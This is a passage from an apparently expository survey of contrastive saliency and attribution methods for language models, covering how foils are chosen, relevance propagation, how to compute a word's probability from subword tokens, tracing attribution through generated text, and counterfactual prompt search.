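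Ferrando and colleagues tested their split, though without foils. They used it to find the German word that contributed most to each English word, then compared the results with human alignments of 508 sentence pairs. The error rate was 26%, compared with 49% when they read the alignment from the attention weights.

### Contrasts in newer models

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are now mainly of historical interest, and the ranking of methods on GPT-2 doesn't hold for later models. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated the subject-verb test on about 29,000 natural sentences, using models including Meta's Llama 3.2. They found that an earlier test by Ferrando and colleagues on similar sentences had often marked the wrong word as the verb's subject. After they corrected this, ALTI-Logit's score for the smallest GPT-2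 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

They compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and AttnLRP, a version of LRP that also passes part of the score back through the attention weights. All the explanations were contrastive and used the verb's other form as the foil. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks for the sentences the models got right.

| Method | Smallest GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
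|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Arras and colleagues can't explain why the best method differs between the two models, even though the models have similar components. Good results on one family of models are weak evidence that a method will work on another. Gradient times input, which Yin and Neubig used to make their "barking" maps, was no better than random on GPT-2 and only slightly better than random on Llama.

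Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study errors by Qwen3 and Olmo 3, two families of models from 2025, on inputs that included records of agents' work averaging over 12,000 tokens. To compare methods, they took 60 errors and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with the gradient. This is evidence that AttnLRP found words the model depended on, because the test measures the model's behavior rather than agreement with the rules of grammar. But they didn't compare the results with maps made without a foil, and the test didn't require the masked model to choose the foil.

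Each of the answers being compared may also have several possible first tokens. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that rate a patient's risk as "HIGH" or "LOW". It groups the tokens for each answer and explains the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities, the same comparison that Visser and colleagues made between groups of image classes. To score each prompt token, the method multiplies the gradient by the model's internal numbers for that token at each layer, not only at the input. The paper presents the resulting maps as illustrations, not as a statistical test.

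A contrastive explanation can also cite the model's training data instead of its input. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses BLiMP's sentence pairs to look for the training examples that led a model to prefer the acceptable sentence. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would differ if a given example had been given less weight in training. It applies them to a smooth function of the margin by which the model prefers the acceptable sentence, averaged over many pairs. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin contribute little to this average. A separate set of pairs is used to test the effect of removing the influential examples from the training data.

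## Choosing the alternative to compare with

GPT-2's map for "barking" highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking", so the choice of foil largely determines the explanation. The same is true when people explain things to each other. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. As Besch and Gerstenberg point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

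The wording of the question fits both foils. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, concludes that such a question does not itself specify a foil, though people are good at inferring the intended one.

Researchers usually choose one of four foils: the correct answer, the model's second choice, an alternative from a dataset of paired sentences, or the answer the questioner expected.

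### The correct answer and the runner-up

The correct answer is the natural foil for someone who wants to fix a mistake. But using it requires knowing the correct answer, and a free-form text may have many correct continuations. It can also give a false impression of how close the decision was. Suppose a classifier reads a surgeon's biography and assigns probabilities of 0.60 to physician, 0.39 to dentist and 0.01 to surgeon. A saliency map for "physician rather than surgeon" compares the output with a label that had almost no probability, and removing the words it highlights might only change the answer to "dentist".

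The runner-up is the model's second most likely answer, so it can be read directly from the output. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, use it as the default foil in a method that works with any classifier. They collect or generate examples similar to the input and train a decision tree to separate the foil from all other classes. They then find the branch that contains the input and the nearest branch that leads to the foil, and explain the output with the conditions that appear only on the foil's branch. On three small datasets with 4 to 13 features, the explanations had about one or two conditions on average. They acknowledge that the second most likely class may not be the one the user has in mind, and a user who wonders why the classifier didn't answer "nurse" learns little from a comparison with "dentist".

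A single runner-up also leaves out any third class that was nearly as probable. Subtracting the average of all the other classes would include it, but spreading the foil evenly over many classes is much like having no foil. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* found that subtracting the average hardly changed the heatmaps for bird photographs, because each class counted for so little. In a related test, the researchers altered images in the direction that each type of map indicated. Following maps made with the runner-up, or with all the other classes weighted by probability, raised the target's probability, whereas following maps made with the simple average mainly raised its logit, as did following plain maps, which have no foil.

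### Pairs from a dataset

Yin and Neubig took their targets and foils from BLiMP's *minimal pairs*, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines as pairs of sequences that differ in a single token. These pairs make the test well controlled, because the target and foil differ in only one respect, such as gender, and a program can repeat it thousands of times.

The drawback is that the model may never have written either sequence. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) shows how this can mislead. Vamvas and Sennrich tested claims they had good reason to think false about English-to-German translation models, such as that the models replace ordinary nouns with *Ding* ("thing") or use the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. Both errors are very rare in the models' own translations.

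Vamvas and Sennrich added these errors to human translations and checked which version the models scored higher. They did the same with machine translations, which are closer to what the models would generate. The table shows how often small models, trained to imitate the output of larger ones, scored the version with the error higher.

| Error | Pairs from human translations | Pairs from machine translations |
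|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for another noun | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Genitive for dative | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Missing clause | 28.7% | 13.7% |

A researcher who used only the human translations might conclude that the models often write the wrong genitive, and might then produce saliency maps to explain a preference that almost never affects the output. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend building pairs from machine-generated text to understand what a model normally writes. Pairs written by people remain useful for testing how a model handles unlikely text, for example when a user requires particular terminology.

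### What the questioner expected

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, object that a foil taken from the model may be unrelated to the point on which a person disagrees with the model. Their system recommends physical exercises. A separate model predicts what an average person would recommend, and the explanation covers only how the two recommendations differ.

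In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw explanations with a predicted foil improved at the task more than those who saw ordinary explanations. They also improved more than people given a random foil, but that difference was only marginally significant. Another group entered their own answers first, and the system used those as the foils. This group did no better than the group with predicted foils, and rated their own competence and autonomy lower.

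This kind of foil suits teaching better than debugging. The model may have given the expected answer almost no probability. Comparing with that answer can then correct the person's misunderstanding, but it won't show which alternatives were close to being chosen.

### When nobody states the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people infer an unstated foil. They showed 200 people 15 short descriptions of everyday situations. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air is hotter inside than outside, and opening the window works better than the air conditioning. Sally then opens the window, and someone asks why. The person could be asking why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than using the air conditioning.

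One group of participants chose the alternative, or foil, that they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged the same alternatives. One judged what could happen next, before learning the outcome, another judged what was closest to what happened, and the third judged what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. People therefore seem to use the outcome to work out what the questioner found surprising about it. The study used only five basic scenarios, each with three ready-made foils, and written questions lack the spoken emphasis that often shows which contrast someone means.

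Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human answer for 12 of the 15 descriptions, GPT-5.2 for 10, and two smaller models for 6 and 5. No model's judgments about what could have happened predicted its own choice of foil better than assuming that all three foils were equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil. Newer models might do better.

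A program with explicit goals and plans can list the possible foils. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes an imaginary agent that wants coffee. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own staff card. The full explanation has six parts:

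- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann isn't in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the model fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the only remaining reasons are that it had a card and preferred to use it.

When the question names no foil, Winikoff explains the action against every valid foil and gives the *union* of the explanations. This leaves out a reason only if it is irrelevant to all the valid foils. Intuitively, a valid foil is an action that the agent didn't take but could have taken instead. Checking this directly would mean searching through possible courses of action, so Winikoff instead requires that the two actions belong to different options at some choice point, and that each be a possible first step of its option.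 Going to the shop is a valid foil for fetching the card, but paying at the shop isn't, because the agent would have to go there first.

The union is safe but may be as long as the full explanation. In the coffee example, Winikoff's definitions keep all six reasons when the foil is going to the shop, so the union is the full explanation. The rule can shorten the answer more for actions later in a plan, when earlier choices no longer provide valid foils.

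Guessing a single foil is riskier. In Winikoff's experiment, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The foil was flipping it by throwing, so the robot explained only that it had a spatula and left out that the first side was ready. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they hadn't thought of throwing as an alternative.

*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) also uses a formal definition to supply the foil when the question doesn't state one. It covers programs that reach conclusions by working out which arguments defeat which others. In its main example, the explanations are the same whether the question states the foil or the definition supplies it.

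### Valid foils among tens of thousands of tokens

Winikoff's idea of a valid foil excludes almost nothing in a language model. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the model could have written any of them instead of the target, and combining the maps for the whole vocabulary would probably highlight most of the input. Lipton's requirement that the target and foil have a largely similar history doesn't narrow the choice, because every candidate follows exactly the same text. Checking whether a foil has a map doesn't help either, since Yin and Neubig could compute one for each of the 10,000 tokens they grouped. To narrow the choice, one has to consider what a token means and what would follow it.

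A probable alternative may be another wording of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how strings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one idea between them. If "PC" is the runner-up to "computer", contrasting the two explains only the choice of wording. When the right answer has many synonyms, the split can even make a wrong answer rank first.

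*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a way to check whether synonyms could have changed which choice ranks first in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the leading choice has a probability of 0.50, the next has 0.30, and all strings that aren't among the choices total 0.15. Even if all of those strings were synonyms of the second choice, it would have only 0.45, so synonyms can't have changed the result. When the gap between the top two choices is smaller than the total for the other strings, one can add up the probabilities of strings that share a meaning and compare the sums.

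Two tokens with different meanings may still lead to the same result. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that exchanging a single token for another probable one usually changes only surface features of the text, but that some exchanges can change everything that follows. For example, if a model is working out who the British head of state is, writing that the current year is 2021 rather than 2024 can lead to a different answer.

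A model's uncertainty isn't enough to identify the tokens whose replacement would change the result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports that uncertainty-based methods often pick positions where the model is choosing between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". It instead substitutes the alternative token, has the model continue the text several times, and measures the effect on the result. This suggests a demanding way to test a foil when explaining a mistake, which is to replace the wrong token with the foil and check whether the model then reaches the right answer. Tan and colleagues apply this test to language models' failures on standard benchmarks.

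### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To trace a failure back to the prompt, Tan and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a number computed by the model among the parts of the input. In the contrastive version, the number is the logit difference. The *relevance* of a part is its share, which can be negative. The method works backwards:

1. Run the model and compute the wrong token's logit minus the better token's.
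2. Divide this difference among the numbers in the final representation, according to how much each one added to it or subtracted from it.
3. Pass each number's relevance back to the numbers in the layer below that produced it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Repeat down to the embeddings, and add up the relevance of each input token.

For a number $j$ that is a weighted sum of inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, the basic rule in the third step is

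$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance to be passed back. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and their weights are 3 and −2. They contribute 6 and −2, which add up to 4. If this sum has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. The total is still 2, an instance of what *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) calls the conservation law: relevance is neither created nor destroyed on its way back to the input.

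The basic rule covers only weighted sums, so other operations need their own rules. For example, Arras and colleagues pass relevance back unchanged through a function applied to a single number. The choice of rules affects the scores. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which explains models trained on gene activity in cells, therefore tests combinations of rules on each model by masking genes and keeps the most faithful combination.

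AttnLRP, the version that Tan and colleagues use, doesn't conserve relevance exactly, so its scores may not add up to the logit difference. It needs only one backward pass and works like gradient times input with a modified gradient. Tan and colleagues also build *attribution graphs*, which show how relevance moves between the representations of different tokens from layer to layer.

### Finding one wrong token and one better one

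Tan and colleagues collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), GAIA2 (agents in a simulated environment), MATH (mathematics) and EvalPlus (coding). They mainly used the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but used a 4-billion-parameter one for GAIA2.

The target was the first token at which the output left a correct path. Four other language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, and the checkers approved 86% to 97% of these proposals.

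To choose the foil, the researchers looked through the model's ten most probable tokens at that position and took the highest-ranked one that led to a correct answer. If none did, they looked at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that failed too, they tried to choose a token by hand. Finally, the target's logit had to exceed the foil's by more than 1. The table shows the percentage of failures excluded at each stage and the percentage that remained. The columns don't all add up to 100%, and Tan and colleagues don't explain why.

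| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Output never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| No target found | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| No foil found | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Usable pairs | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |

### What the maps showed

For most of the usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues judged that the saliency map alone was enough to identify what had gone wrong. They describe two patterns that can occur together, the more common being too little weight on a relevant token. For example, one prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, but after "In the land of thy golden halls", the model wrote a comma instead of "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma,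 but its score did so only in the 4-billion-parameter model, not in this one.

In the other pattern, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. One task was to find the even digits between *a* and *b*, regardless of which was larger. The model began its range with *a* instead of the smaller number, and an earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score in favor of this mistake.

These judgments depend partly on the annotators. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion they agreed in 83% of cases, though the researchers measured this only on EvalPlus. The category "too little weight" is also very broad. Whenever a model scores a wrong token above the right one, the evidence for the right one was in some sense too weak, so an annotator who knows which word should have mattered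 can often apply the label.

The saliency map gave no clue in 23 of 57 failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus. An attribution graph sometimes helped. In one case, the model wrote "First" instead of the correct opening double angle bracket, and the map showed substantial evidence for both. The graph showed that evidence for the bracket briefly overtook evidence for "First" at layer 16, before later layers reversed the order.

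Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with a graph. After "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$", one model preferred "0" as the next digit, although "1" was correct. Explaining this error may require tracing the calculation through individual numbers inside the model. In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the marker at the start of the text and hardly any from the reasoning. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a bias built into the model. They also tried to sort the 23 difficult failures into types by the structure of their graphs, but found no clear groups.

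### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues then ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the IFEval cases that the smallest model had failed. Most of the logit differences moved towards the better token, and in most cases the larger models gave it the higher logit. The tokens that stated the constraint, such as "not allowed to use any commas", changed from neutral or slightly favoring the mistake to clearly counting against it. Where a larger model still made the mistake, the scores were nearly the same as in the smallest model.

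They made a similar comparison within the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, starting from failures at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The average logit difference fell steadily as training continued. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly because the task description and the answer so far favored the mistake less strongly. The constraint's influence changed more gradually. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, had only a small effect.

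Tan and colleagues take these results as evidence that larger models and further training correct mistakes for the right reasons, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They selected the failures because the smallest model or the earliest checkpoint got them wrong, so almost any other version would do better on them. And since the scores roughly divide up the logit difference, a model that prefers the right token will tend to have more negative scores whatever it relies on. The stronger evidence is *where* the scores changed, particularly on the words that stated the constraint.

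### Whether the filter favors easy failures

The analysis left out between 59% and 83% of the failures, and those it included were probably easier to explain. Requiring a foil that repairs the answer selects mistakes caused by a single choice, the kind that a map of one logit difference can explain. It excludes errors that build up over many steps and failures in which the model couldn't have completed the task even with help. The foil also usually came from the model's own ten most probable tokens. In those cases the model already had some support for the right answer, so the prompt was more likely to contain evidence for it.

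The MATH results show that a usable pair doesn't guarantee an explanation. MATH kept the largest share of its failures but also had the most unexplained failures. This comparison doesn't rule out a bias within each benchmark, because arithmetic may be harder to trace than instruction-following regardless of the filter.

Tan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of foil matters. For each of 12 failures, they made three additional pairs and compared the ten tokens that most favored the mistake. On average, 7.5 of the ten were the same as with the original foil. They conclude that the results are stable and that researchers could relax the requirement. But tokens that favor the mistake are the least likely to change with the foil, since they partly reflect support for the target alone. Comparing the tokens that favor the *foil* would be a harder test. All 12 failures also had an original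 pair, which means they had already passed the filter, so the result doesn't extend to the failures it excluded.

Even if the maps had explained every usable failure, they would have covered only 17% of the failures on GAIA2 and 41% on MATH. A looser rule could accept a foil that improves the answer without fully repairing it. Checking whether the maps explain the additional failures as often as the original ones would then measure the bias directly. Tan and colleagues leave more flexible foils to future work.

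## From single tokens to words and whole answers

Tan and colleagues reduce each failure to a wrong token and a better one. People more often ask about words or whole answers, such as why an Italian translation has "studentessa" (a female student) rather than "studente" (a male one). *The Unheard Alternative* describes two difficulties with such pairs. The target and foil may have different numbers of subword tokens, and one may be the beginning of the other.

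"Studentessa" has both problems. The translation model writes "studente" as a single token and "studentessa" as that token followed by "ssa". At the first step, the target and foil are the same token, so their logit difference is zero and there is nothing to attribute. The model makes the choice one step later, between "ssa" and all the tokens that could follow a finished "studente".

Yin and Neubig avoided the problem by using only single-token targets and foils. Comparing words that span several tokens requires computing each word's probability from the probabilities of its tokens.

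### Three ways to compute a word's probability

The simplest way is to multiply. If a word $w$ consists of the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and follows the text $c$, the product is

$$P(w\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid c,w_{<i})$$

where $w_{<i}$ stands for the word's earlier tokens. Each additional token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, which favors words with few tokens. If the foil is the beginning of the target, its product can never be lower than the target's, whichever word the model prefers.

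*Length normalization* takes the $n$th root of the product, which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. This removes the penalty for extra tokens, but the resulting scores are no longer probabilities, and the scores of two competing words can add up to more than 1.

The third way corrects the product for where words end. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, point out that many models, including the GPT family and Mistral, use tokens that mark the beginning of a word but not its end. After "She saw the", the token "mark" could be a whole word or the start of "marker", and its probability covers both. Only the next token settles which it is. Let $B$ be the set of tokens that begin a new word, together with the symbol that ends the text. The word's probability is then

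$$p(w\mid c)=P(w\mid c)\;\frac{\sum_{s\in B}p(s\mid c,w)}{\sum_{s\in B}p(s\mid c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word ends after its last token. The denominator is the same probability for the previous word, "the". We divide by it because "the" could have continued, for example into "them", and we already know that it didn't. As an invented example, suppose "mark" has a probability of 0.10, a new word follows it 70% of the time, and a new word follows "the" 95% of the time. The corrected probability is 0.10 × 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.074.

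The correction needs no extra runs, because a single pass over the text gives the probability of every possible next token at each position. It does require deciding what ends a word. If $B$ leaves out punctuation, for example, "studente" followed by a comma counts as unfinished. Models whose tokens mark the ends of words don't need the correction, except where they omit the mark, as many do before punctuation.

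Even the corrected figure covers only the standard way of splitting a word. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that Llama 2 splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", although "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same text. They prove that adding up the probabilities of all possible splits is computationally hard.

### "Studentessa" and its prefix

In the example from *The Unheard Alternative*, a speaker says in a talk, "I was the classic Asian student". The model translates this into Italian as "la classica studentessa asiatica". Multiplying the token probabilities in each word gives 0.899 for the feminine "studentessa" and 0.908 for the masculine "studente", so the word the model didn't write appears more probable than the one it wrote.

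After writing "studente", the model gave "ssa" a probability of about 0.99 (0.899 / 0.908), so nearly all of the 0.908 belongs to "studentessa". The correction lowers the probability of the word "studente" to 0.004.

Length normalization would give "studentessa" the square root of 0.899, or 0.948, and leave "studente" at 0.908. The order is right, but the margin is far too small. If "ssa" had a probability between about 0.5 and 0.9, "studentessa" would still be the likelier word, but length normalization would rank it below "studente".

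The choice of formula strongly affects the relative score, which depends on the target's share of the two probabilities. Multiplication gives "studentessa" a share of 0.50, the highest possible value, because the foil's product is at least as large. The correction raises the share above 0.99, so an explanation based on the products would make a clear preference look like a tie.

Such cases were rare. The researchers found fewer than ten in which multiplication ranked the foil above the word the model had written. To compare the three formulas overall, they deleted the parts of the recordings that each set of maps ranked highest. They then measured the flip rate, which is how often the model switched from target to foil, counting only outputs that still contained one of the two. Multiplication and the correction did not differ significantly in any of the three languages (*p* = 0.61 for French,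 1.00 for Spanish and 0.66 for Italian). Length normalization did significantly worse for French, and the researchers don't know why.

These *p*-values are only a rough guide because the measurements compared aren't independent. They come from the same recordings at successive amounts of deletion. In most pairs, such as "curiosa" and "curioso", neither word is the beginning of the other, so the few exceptions could hardly have changed the averages much.

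Pimentel and Meister similarly found, when they repeated earlier studies of reading times and word lengths, that the correction significantly changed the measured quantities but did not change the studies' conclusions. For contrastive explanations, the correction is mainly useful in individual cases, where it can prevent a badly wrong answer with almost no extra effort.

### Two answers that diverge

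The same multiplication extends from words to whole answers. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and attributes the total to the input. For a contrast, one can subtract the foil's total from the target's. If the target $y$ and the foil $y'$ first differ at token $k$, the result for a prompt $x$ is

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)}=\big(z_{y_k}-z_{y'_k}\big)+\sum_{t>k}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\sum_{t>k}\log p(y'_t\mid x,y'_{<t})$$

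If the two answers first differ at token $k$, the earlier tokens cancel, and token $k$ contributes an ordinary logit difference. After that, the model predicts the two answers' tokens from different contexts, so the other tokens' logits no longer cancel. The two remaining sums measure how predictable the rest of each answer is given its own beginning.

Suppose the target is "The patient should see a dentist" and the foil is "A surgeon should examine the patient first". The logit difference at the first token compares only "The" with "A". The total over all tokens also includes how predictable "first" is at the end of the foil, so a word in the prompt could get a high score for its effect on "first", which has nothing to do with dentists or surgeons. The foil is also longer, which lowers its total. The formula is correct, but it mixes the choice of occupation with grammar, wording and length.

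### The model's own words as input

By the time the translation model reached "studentessa", it had already written "la classica", and both words are feminine. A masculine noun after them would be ungrammatical, so the model's own words are strong evidence for "studentessa". A map that highlights them could be faithful and still not explain why the model began with "la".

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that this makes attribution scores ambiguous, because every token a language model generates is first an output and then an input. To give the scores a definite meaning, one has to specify five things, which together form the *attribution contract*:

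- the number to be explained, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed
- the output to be explained
- the process that generates the output
- the parts of the input that can receive a score

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the map for "noir" scores every earlier token, it mainly highlights "Le chien est", because an adjective is likely to follow those words. If it scores only the prompt, it highlights "black". A third map could explain the whole French sentence in terms of the prompt. All three maps are legitimate, but each suits a different question.

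Reading the first map as if it were the second is a mistake that Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and the map for that fact mostly highlights the summary's own preceding words. This doesn't show that the document played no part, because those words may themselves have come from the document.

Nguyen measured how much this matters in the answers that OLMoE, a small language model, gave to 120 factual questions. The attributions came from integrated gradients, one of the methods that average gradients along a path. The model's own words received 29% of the total attribution, the question only 25%, the general instructions 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%.

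Nguyen then kept the model's words in the input without varying them. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as their totals. On average, only 56% of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same.

The rankings also depended on whether they were based on a token's logit or its log-probability, and the two versions had a correlation of only 0.57. Contrasting two tokens at the same step avoids this disagreement because the difference between the tokens is the same on both scales. It still leaves open which parts of the input can receive a score.

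The percentages come from one attribution method and one model, with answers of at most 16 tokens, so they may not apply to longer texts. Also, if the model's words are held fixed, the map would leave out any influence that the recording had through the model's earlier words. For example, with "la classica" fixed, hiding the part of the recording that led to the feminine might have little effect on "studentessa", because the article still requires a feminine noun.

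### Passing credit back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include that indirect influence by tracing it through the generated text. Their method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that scores single steps. In their experiments, they apply it to sentences rather than tokens:

1. For each generated sentence, score the prompt's sentences and all the earlier generated ones.
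2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Start from the sentence to be explained. Wherever credit falls on a generated sentence, divide it among that sentence's own sources, until all the credit is on the prompt.

Suppose a prompt says in three sentences that Ann has three boxes, that each box holds four pens, and that she gives two pens away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Suppose also that 0.6 of the credit for the second line goes to the first line and 0.4 goes to the sentence about giving pens away. If the first line depends equally on the other two sentences, passing its 0.6 back gives each of them 0.3. A method that kept only the direct scores on the prompt would give all the credit to the sentence about giving pens away.

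With the normalized scores in a matrix $A$, where each row holds one sentence's sources, the total influence along all paths is

$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is direct influence, the second passes through one generated sentence, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested five attribution methods with and without CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They inserted irrelevant sentences into school mathematics problems and measured what fraction of the relevant sentences received a reasonable share of the credit, defined as 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved the score in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average gain across all 20 was 40%. The largest gain was from 0.20 to 0.46, and no combination scored above 0.64, so the maps still gave many relevant sentences too little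 or too much credit.

They also removed sentences from the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE won all 80 comparisons in their main results, which is better evidence of faithfulness than the first test provided. The average improvement was 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on two other sets of tasks, though some of the differences were tiny.

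One of their examples is less convincing. A model had to list three facts from its prompt, and CAGE's map for the second and third facts also highlighted the source of the first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model was tracking what it had already listed. But CAGE passes credit to that source whenever the first line of the list has a positive score, for whatever reason.

CAGE doesn't use a foil. Adding one would cause a problem because the second step discards negative scores, which would include the evidence for the foil. Walker and Ewetz discard these scores because they cancel one another and change sign as they pass through the graph. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead computes both positive and negative scores for a whole response, including its reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, it outperformed an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.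 According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), FlashTrace also follows attribution through the generated tokens.

Conversations have the same structure on a larger scale. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's chatbot that promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which didn't mention insurance. The paper's method repeats the attribution for each earlier message the chatbot wrote, and it traced the promise back to the health reason the customer had given. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

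Following more paths will find more sources, but the method also did better on a measure that penalizes wrong links. In many of the tests, GPT-4.1 had written the conversation and a smaller model supplied the scores, so those results show where in the conversation the information could have come from, not what GPT-4.1 relied on.

### Foils for whole responses

None of these methods supplies a foil for a whole response. A classifier has a fixed list of alternatives, but a news article has many possible summaries. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) concludes that an explanation usually can't let a person predict one exact output. Methods that contrast whole responses therefore define the foil by a property, and any response with that property counts as the foil.

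Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, change the prompt until the response differs from the original in a way that the user has chosen. The result is a counterfactual input rather than a saliency map. If $x_0$ is the original prompt and $M(x)$ the model's response to a prompt $x$, they look for

$$\min_x f(x_0,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\big(x_0,M(x_0),M(x)\big)\ge\delta$$

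Here $f$ counts the changes to the prompt, $g$ scores the new response against the original one, and $\delta$ is the score needed to count as a foil. They use three versions of $g$:

- *Contradiction* uses a natural language inference model to estimate how likely the new response is to contradict the original.
- *Preference* uses a model trained to predict which of two replies is more helpful, and requires the new one to be worse.
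- *Dissimilarity*, for summaries, rewards responses that share little wording with the original when the prompts are still similar.

The simpler of the two algorithms replaces one piece of the prompt at a time, using T5 to fill the gap, and runs the model on each version. If no response passes the threshold, it keeps the best version and changes another piece. The other algorithm, for long prompts, limits the number of runs and concentrates them on the most promising versions. In one example, Llama 3.1 gave an informative answer when the prompt asked about the "most important" part of its job instead of the "worst".

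On 500 prompts about moral questions, the second algorithm found a less preferred response for 88% to 95% of prompts and a contradictory one for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the size of the pieces. Luss and colleagues also compared their search with asking a language model to edit the prompt so that the new response would contradict the original. The language model succeeded for only 12% to 15% of prompts, compared with 75% to 85% for the search. But the search had an advantage, because it could try many prompts and check each response, while the language model had one attempt.

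The quality of the foil also depends on the scoring function. Two summaries can share few words and still have the same meaning, so a high dissimilarity score may reflect only a change of wording. If the contradiction model makes a mistake, the search may return a prompt that triggers the mistake instead of one that reverses the answer.

A changed response may also be due to chance rather than to the changed prompt. When a system draws its tokens at random, running the original prompt again might have produced the same response. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc therefore contrast distributions of responses in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026). They run each prompt several times, score every response for some trait with a classifier, and combine the scores. An explanation is a minimal set of words or sentences in the prompt that, when masked, moves the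 combined score past a threshold.

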